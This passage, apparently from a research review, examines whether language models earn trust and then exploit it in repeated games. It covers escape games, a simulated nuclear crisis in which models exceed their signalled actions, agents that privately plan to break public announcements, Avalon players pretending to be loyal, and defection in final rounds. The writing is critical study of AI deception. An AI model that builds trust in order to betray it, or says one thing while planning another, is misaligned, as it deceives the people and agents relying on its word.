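This experiment most directly tests one of the five signs: whether an agent will give up an immediate advantage because of how others respond to its record. Merchants that dropped false claims made their listings less attractive, but a better score brought them more sales later. However, the score is not a belief about a hidden type, and the platform applied the same rule to everyone.

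The weak effect of the penalty alone also shows how these merchants differ from Q-learners, which would adjust automatically after losing sales. The merchants' weights stayed fixed, so a lost sale could change their behaviour only if they connected it with something they had written, and they usually did not until the note prompted them to look for the connection.

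## Language models that earn trust and then break it in repeated games

An agent gains by breaking trust only if its partners have stopped being careful. In the market experiments, language-model buyers made little use of sellers' records, so sellers gained little from an honest record. In other settings, models respond much more strongly to a partner's past behavior.

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams of four agents play a series of escape games. Three agents ran the same language model and a script controlled the fourth. Each agent knew one part of a password and could either pay a coin to check another part or rely on its teammates. An agent that offered a wrong password died. When the scripted agent was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks a game, compared with 4.9 when it had no memory of earlier games. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also cut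 their checks by roughly 60% or more, while two smaller models changed much less.

In another version, the scripted agent was reliable for three games and then failed twice in a row. Opus went back up to 2.5 checks a game, still only about half its rate with no history. After two consecutive failures early on, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner that had failed, but only 24% when the two failures came far apart. An agent that wanted to cheat a partner like Sonnet could do well by spacing out its betrayals, much like the seller in Pei's model that shirks once every K rounds.

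Chen's scripted agent had no plan to cheat anyone. Other experiments let the models themselves decide whether to keep their word.

### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models from all three companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had appeared in other experiments by mid-2026, and later generations have followed.

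Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, signalled what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender through conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The player with the higher-valued action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Models could see what their rival had signalled and done over the last five turns, and the worst violations stayed in view for longer.

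Payne counts a signal as matched if the action was within 50 points of it. Claude's record depended heavily on how far the crisis had escalated:

| Value of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Fell short of it | Exceeded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

In Payne's reading, Claude deliberately built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it once they were high. Its rivals rated its signals highly credible about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for Gemini, whose actions matched its signals only 50% of the time. Claude often went further than it had announced, and its rivals failed to adjust even though they could see its record.

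The most dramatic case is a game with a 20-turn limit in which GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint against Gemini for 18 turns. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 threatened more than it carried out, and predicted another conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as having turned its reputation for restraint into a weapon.

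GPT-5.2 chose the same campaign it had signalled on that turn, so it did not break its word. The reasoning Payne quotes is about lost territory and the approaching deadline, not about what Gemini expected. Payne leaves open whether the model intended the reversal. GPT-5.2 benefited from a reputation, but there is little sign that it had built one in order to benefit from it.

### A strategy or a drift towards escalation

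Part of the pattern in Claude's record may come from how Payne measured it, because the table groups turns by the action Claude took. If Claude had picked its signals and actions independently and at random, its highest actions would still nearly always have exceeded its signals, and its lowest would often have fallen short, which is roughly the pattern in the table. But random choice cannot explain why Claude's actions were on average 27 points above its signals.

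The 50-point rule is also more lenient at the low end of the scale. A model could signal military exercises (40), launch a full-scale conventional assault (80), and still count as having matched its signal. Between 250 and 950, neighbouring actions are at least 100 points apart, so any difference is a mismatch. Accidents also raised between 5% and 15% of nuclear-level actions by one to three steps. When describing GPT-5.2's last strike, Payne lists the result of the accident as the action. If the table does the same, some of Claude's apparent deceptions were accidents, though probably not most of them.

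There are also few observations. The published percentages imply that Claude took only about 45 actions above 200, out of roughly 190, across 13 games.

Even if Claude really was less honest in severe crises, its earlier honesty may not have been an attempt to build trust and exploit it later. It may have been more willing to go beyond its signals when it was losing. In one game it signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened to destroy cities (850), explaining that its position was catastrophic. This was turn 40, the last possible turn, so a reputation for honesty was also no longer useful to it.

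Two features of the game make a reputation strategy less likely. First, a model could signal whatever it meant to do, so it sacrificed nothing by being honest early on. Second, Payne describes a turn order in which a player sees its rival's signal only after both have acted. If so, a false signal could not mislead anyone on the turn it was sent, although another passage in the paper calls signals a channel for communication within the turn.

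The effect of deadlines is clearer, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of eight games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the deadline games would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Its average action also rose from 78 to 200. But the deadline games used different stories. In one, the players were told that survival required a decisive nuclear strike before the enemy launched its own, and in another that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

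The 21 games show that these models often did more than they had announced, but are too few to distinguish a plan to betray trust from a general drift towards escalation. That drift was strong, as both sides at least threatened to use nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and no model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. A better test would start some games in a severe crisis with no history and hide the players' records in others.

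It is also doubtful that toughness helped by changing what rivals did. Rivals backed down after only 4 of 28 uses of nuclear weapons. They backed down 27% of the time after explicit threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). It is hard to say whether the threats helped without knowing how often rivals backed down without them.

The models wrote about their rivals' beliefs, and Gemini explicitly planned to profit from a mistaken belief about its type. After an accident raised one of its actions, it reasoned that its rival must now think it more reckless than it was, and that it could use this to secure its gains. But the prompt asked each model every turn how well its rival could judge its credibility, so the experiment does not show that models would think of this unprompted.

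### Announcements that agents planned to break

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated intentions from promises more clearly. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do and what it would tell the others. The agents then announced their actions one after another, and each privately chose what to do. After seeing the results, they rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings went into the next round's planning prompt.

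The study covered six games and 126 conditions, 18 with five copies of one model and 108 with a mixture of two models. Each condition had 20 trials of ten rounds. When all the agents were copies of one model, the share of announcements they broke ranged from 0% for Claude, in a game that rewards everyone for matching effort, to 98.6% for Llama, in a game about a crowded bar. GPT-5.2's share ranged from 15% to 97% across games, and none of the three models had a fixed level of honesty.

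In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were already in the agent's private plan to say one thing and do another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses 5 unless at least one player gives up a gain of 1. Only 4.5% of its breaks in that game were in the plan, and it seems usually to have changed its plan after receiving the other players' announcements.

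An agent can break an announcement without exploiting anyone, as the diners' game shows. Five diners agree to split a bill equally. The cheap dish gives a diner 5 units of enjoyment and costs 2, and the expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment but only 1.2 to each diner's share of the bill, so that diner gains 3.8 and the other four lose 1.2 each. Each diner earns 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one.

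| Group of five copies | Usual announcement | Usual order | Announcements broken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 97% | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Expensive | Cheap | 98% | 2.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first round | Cheap | Expensive | 100% | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, later rounds | Expensive | Expensive | 6% to 28% | 2.00 |

Llama's agents broke nearly every announcement by acting more generously than they had said they would, which left everyone better off than if they had kept their word. GPT-5.2's agents broke theirs by acting more selfishly, but nobody lost by believing them, because ordering the expensive dish is more profitable whatever the others do. Hardly anyone believed them anyway, and the average trust rating was 1.2 out of 5. An agent exploits a partner only if the partner relies on its promise and does worse as a result.

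That did happen in mixed groups. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned about 6 a round while they earned about 2. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. We would expect these payoffs if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama agents ordered the cheap one about half the time. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as mere talk. The gap was there from the first round, before any agent had a record, so Claude was not exploiting a reputation it had built earlier.

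The order of events also conflicts with reputation theory, which predicts honesty at first and betrayal near the end. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the diners' game and far fewer after that. It kept making the selfish choice, ordering the expensive dish, but more often announced it truthfully. In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, both Claude and GPT-5.2 began by breaking nearly all their announcements and ended by keeping more than 90% of them. The payoffs imply that Claude's average contribution rose from nothing to about two of its five tokens, whereas GPT-5.2 ended by truthfully announcing that it would give almost nothing.

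Only GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma became clearly less honest. The share of announcements it broke rose from 10% to more than 30% by the fourth round and then levelled off. The prompts did not state how many rounds there would be, so the agents could not have planned a betrayal for the last one.

### What a written plan can reveal

Shi and colleagues warn that the private plans, which look like direct evidence of premeditation, may not reflect the process that produced the action. A model might tend both to order the expensive dish and to describe that order in its plan, without the plan causing the order. The prompt for the final choice also repeated the plan, so a model could have acted on it just to stay consistent with its own text. The planning prompt included separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggested that the two could differ.

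Llama's play in the bar game shows that agents can fail to act on their own written judgments. Agents who go to the bar earn 10 if fewer than half of the group goes and lose 5 otherwise, while those who stay home earn nothing. Llama's agents almost always announced that they would go, perhaps to keep the others away, and then stayed home. They gave one another an average trust rating of 1.1, close to the bottom of the scale, which means that the agent will definitely defect or lie. An agent that acted on this rating would have expected the others to stay home and could have earned 10 by going, but almost none did so in ten rounds.

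Researchers could test whether an agent's plan affects its action by replacing the plan before the agent acts. Suppose an agent writes "announce cheap, order expensive" and researchers put an honest plan in its prompt instead. If the agent still orders the expensive dish, the original plan was probably not the cause. If it switches, the text does influence the action, although researchers still would not know why the model wrote the original plan. Intervening on the model's internal activity, as has been proposed for trained networks, could bring them closer to an explanation.

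### Passing for a loyal player in Avalon

The party game Avalon comes closer to the theory, because some players are bound to one action. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. Teams go on up to five missions, and good wins by completing three. Good players on a mission must support it, while evil players can support or sabotage it. The rules therefore make good players commitment types, and an evil player that supports an early mission is pretending to be one. Supporting the mission gives the good side a point, but sabotaging a two-player mission would immediately reveal the evil player to a good partner.

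Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, ran 188 games among copies of GPT-5.1. Evil players let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games when the model reasoned at medium or high effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. A gap this large would be unusual by chance, but 12 games is a small sample, and the behaviour was slightly more common at medium effort than at high effort. Because the prompt told evil players to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy, the result is evidence that more reasoning helps GPT-5.1 time a betrayal it has been told to attempt, not that it would think of one itself. Letting early missions succeed is also less of a sacrifice than it looks, because evil players can still win at the end by identifying Merlin, the good player who knows who is evil.

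In most of the games, the agents also received notes they had written about one another after earlier games, when they learned everyone's role. Over 50 games, the same five agents referred to past behaviour 105 times in their discussions. The two agents that had received the most praise by game 20 then joined 46% more missions than the two that had received the least.

This may not show reputation at work, because all five agents were the same model under different names and the game dealt out new roles at random each time. Praise for one agent could reflect luck in its roles, and a player who was good before is no more likely to be good now. Choosing a praised player helps only if the notes record habits that give away its current role. There are some signs of such habits, as the agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which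 he was evil. But they wrote this after learning his role, so the description may reflect the role rather than anything they had noticed.

Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, using between five and ten players. The evil side won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. The difference could easily be chance, but if anything, memory helped the players trying to detect deception. Some agents came to distrust reputations altogether. In game 35, an agent named Bob warned that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player had turned evil this time.

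### When models know that the game is ending

Games with a known last round are a sharper test of whether models earn trust and then break it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the prompt gave the number of rounds. The models played one another, copies of themselves, and programs such as Tit-for-Tat.

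Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 began at about 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, far above the 10% to 20% typical of people. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

Affonso compares Gemini's behaviour to the equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues, in which an ordinary player imitates Tit-for-Tat until near the end. The comparison is reasonable because a Gemini player was not told what kind of partner it had, and some partners were Tit-for-Tat programs. Each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player that defects against a cooperator earns 5. Against Tit-for-Tat, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32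 points, compared with 30 for constant cooperation and 14 for constant defection.

Gemini may have worked this out, or it may have followed a simple rule of defecting in the last round. The rule would earn less against another player that used it. Two such players would earn 28 each, and either could earn 30 by defecting one round sooner. Results for Gemini against its own copies, in games of different lengths, would help show whether it considers its partner's reasoning, but the published rates average over all partners, including programs that always defect.

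Claude's cooperation in the last round cannot be an investment in its reputation. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but also that it may not apply backward induction to these choices. Either way, we should be careful about attributing its earlier cooperation to reputation-building. The decline in its cooperation from 100% to 57% may not be an end effect, because retaliation against partners that defected would also lower the average.

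Small open models show an even less regular pattern. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Human players often cooperate for a while and then defect for the rest of the game, and with experience they start defecting earlier. The models often stopped cooperating at irregular times, sometimes early and only briefly.

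### Unrecorded choices and new partners

Jung, Oh and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of whether models behave better when others will see what they did. A model played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with a stranger with a public score between −5 and 5. In half of the trials, the researchers told the model in the prompt that future opponents would see its choice and that the choice would change its own score. In the other half, they told it that its choice was anonymous.

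Three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Olmo-3-7B-Think) cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when their choice was public. The difference was 3.9 points for two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect score of 5 than against those with a 4, as if exploiting the most trusting partners. That effect was small, and all five models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

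This is evidence of one sign of reputation-building, because the models gave up more points when they expected an audience. However, each episode ended after one round, so no future opponent saw the score and a good score never earned the model anything. The models may have responded to a possible future benefit, or the mention of being watched may have been enough to make cooperation seem like the proper answer. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could tell the model that future opponents will see its choice but cannot act on it.

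*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in four social dilemmas under different arrangements meant to support cooperation. Under "repetition", an agent kept the same partner, and a random draw decided whether they played another round. Under "reputation", an agent met a new partner each round and could see that partner's past interactions. Other arrangements let agents hand their decision to a mediator or sign contracts that tied payments to each player's actions.

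All six models consistently defected when they played only once, so their cooperation under the other arrangements did not come from a general tendency to cooperate. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Cooperation from repeated play fell drastically when partners changed, even though the next partner could still see a player's history. Reputation therefore seems to support cooperation less well than repeated play with the same partner does.

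Part of the reason may be that a stranger's record is harder to interpret. If a partner defected in its last game, it may be selfish, or it may have been punishing someone who was. To tell which, an agent needs to know how the player it defected against had behaved before, and so on. With a single regular partner, the agent has seen everything itself. Baker's reinforcement learners had similar trouble with a partner that had defected in self-defence.

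### Strategies learned from text

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about strategy, so a move that looks calculated may be one described in their training data. Human Avalon players know the trick of supporting early missions and call it being a "sleeper agent". The ten-round prisoner's dilemma used the standard textbook payoffs. Payne modelled the two nuclear powers on the United States and the Soviet Union of around 1960, and told whichever model played the second leader that this leader was unpredictable. Gemini's comments on the value of seeming irrational repeated a well-known idea from Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear bargaining.

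Payne argues that such cues did not determine the results, because the three models behaved very differently with the same prompts, whichever side they played, and because imitating the actual Cold War should have led them to manage crises carefully. This is a fair argument against the idea that the models were re-enacting history, but a much weaker one against imitation in general, since the writing on nuclear strategy contains hawks, doves and madmen, and different models could draw on different parts of it. Payne does suggest that Cold War texts that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable may help explain why the models used them so readily.

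Training after pretraining clearly matters too. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% for version 2.0 to 57% for version 3. Such large changes in opposite directions are hard to explain by the game theory in the models' pretraining text, which was probably similar. They also mean that none of these results should be assumed to hold for newer models without testing.

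A language model can apply a correct argument to the wrong situation. In a 30-round game, Qwen3-8B often defected after calculating that defecting scores higher in a single round whatever the partner does, which is the textbook argument for a game played once. Jung, Oh and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best choice for one round may not lead to the highest total. With the reminder, the difference between Qwen's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The incentives had not changed, so the sentence must have affected which argument the model used. Arghal and colleagues found something similar in the Confidence Game, where a model took the user's beliefs into account only if the prompt asked for estimates.

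Imitation and calculation can overlap. People also learn strategies from books, and a model that has read why a strategy works might apply the reasoning correctly to a new case. An experimenter could put the chain-store game in an unfamiliar setting, with no mention of firms or entry, and vary the discount factor, which sets how much the future counts. This would test whether the model's behaviour follows the payoffs or the resemblance to a familiar story. A model that works from the payoffs should stop fighting the first rival once the discount factor falls below 1/3, while one that has only learned that tough players scare off challengers would probably keep fighting.
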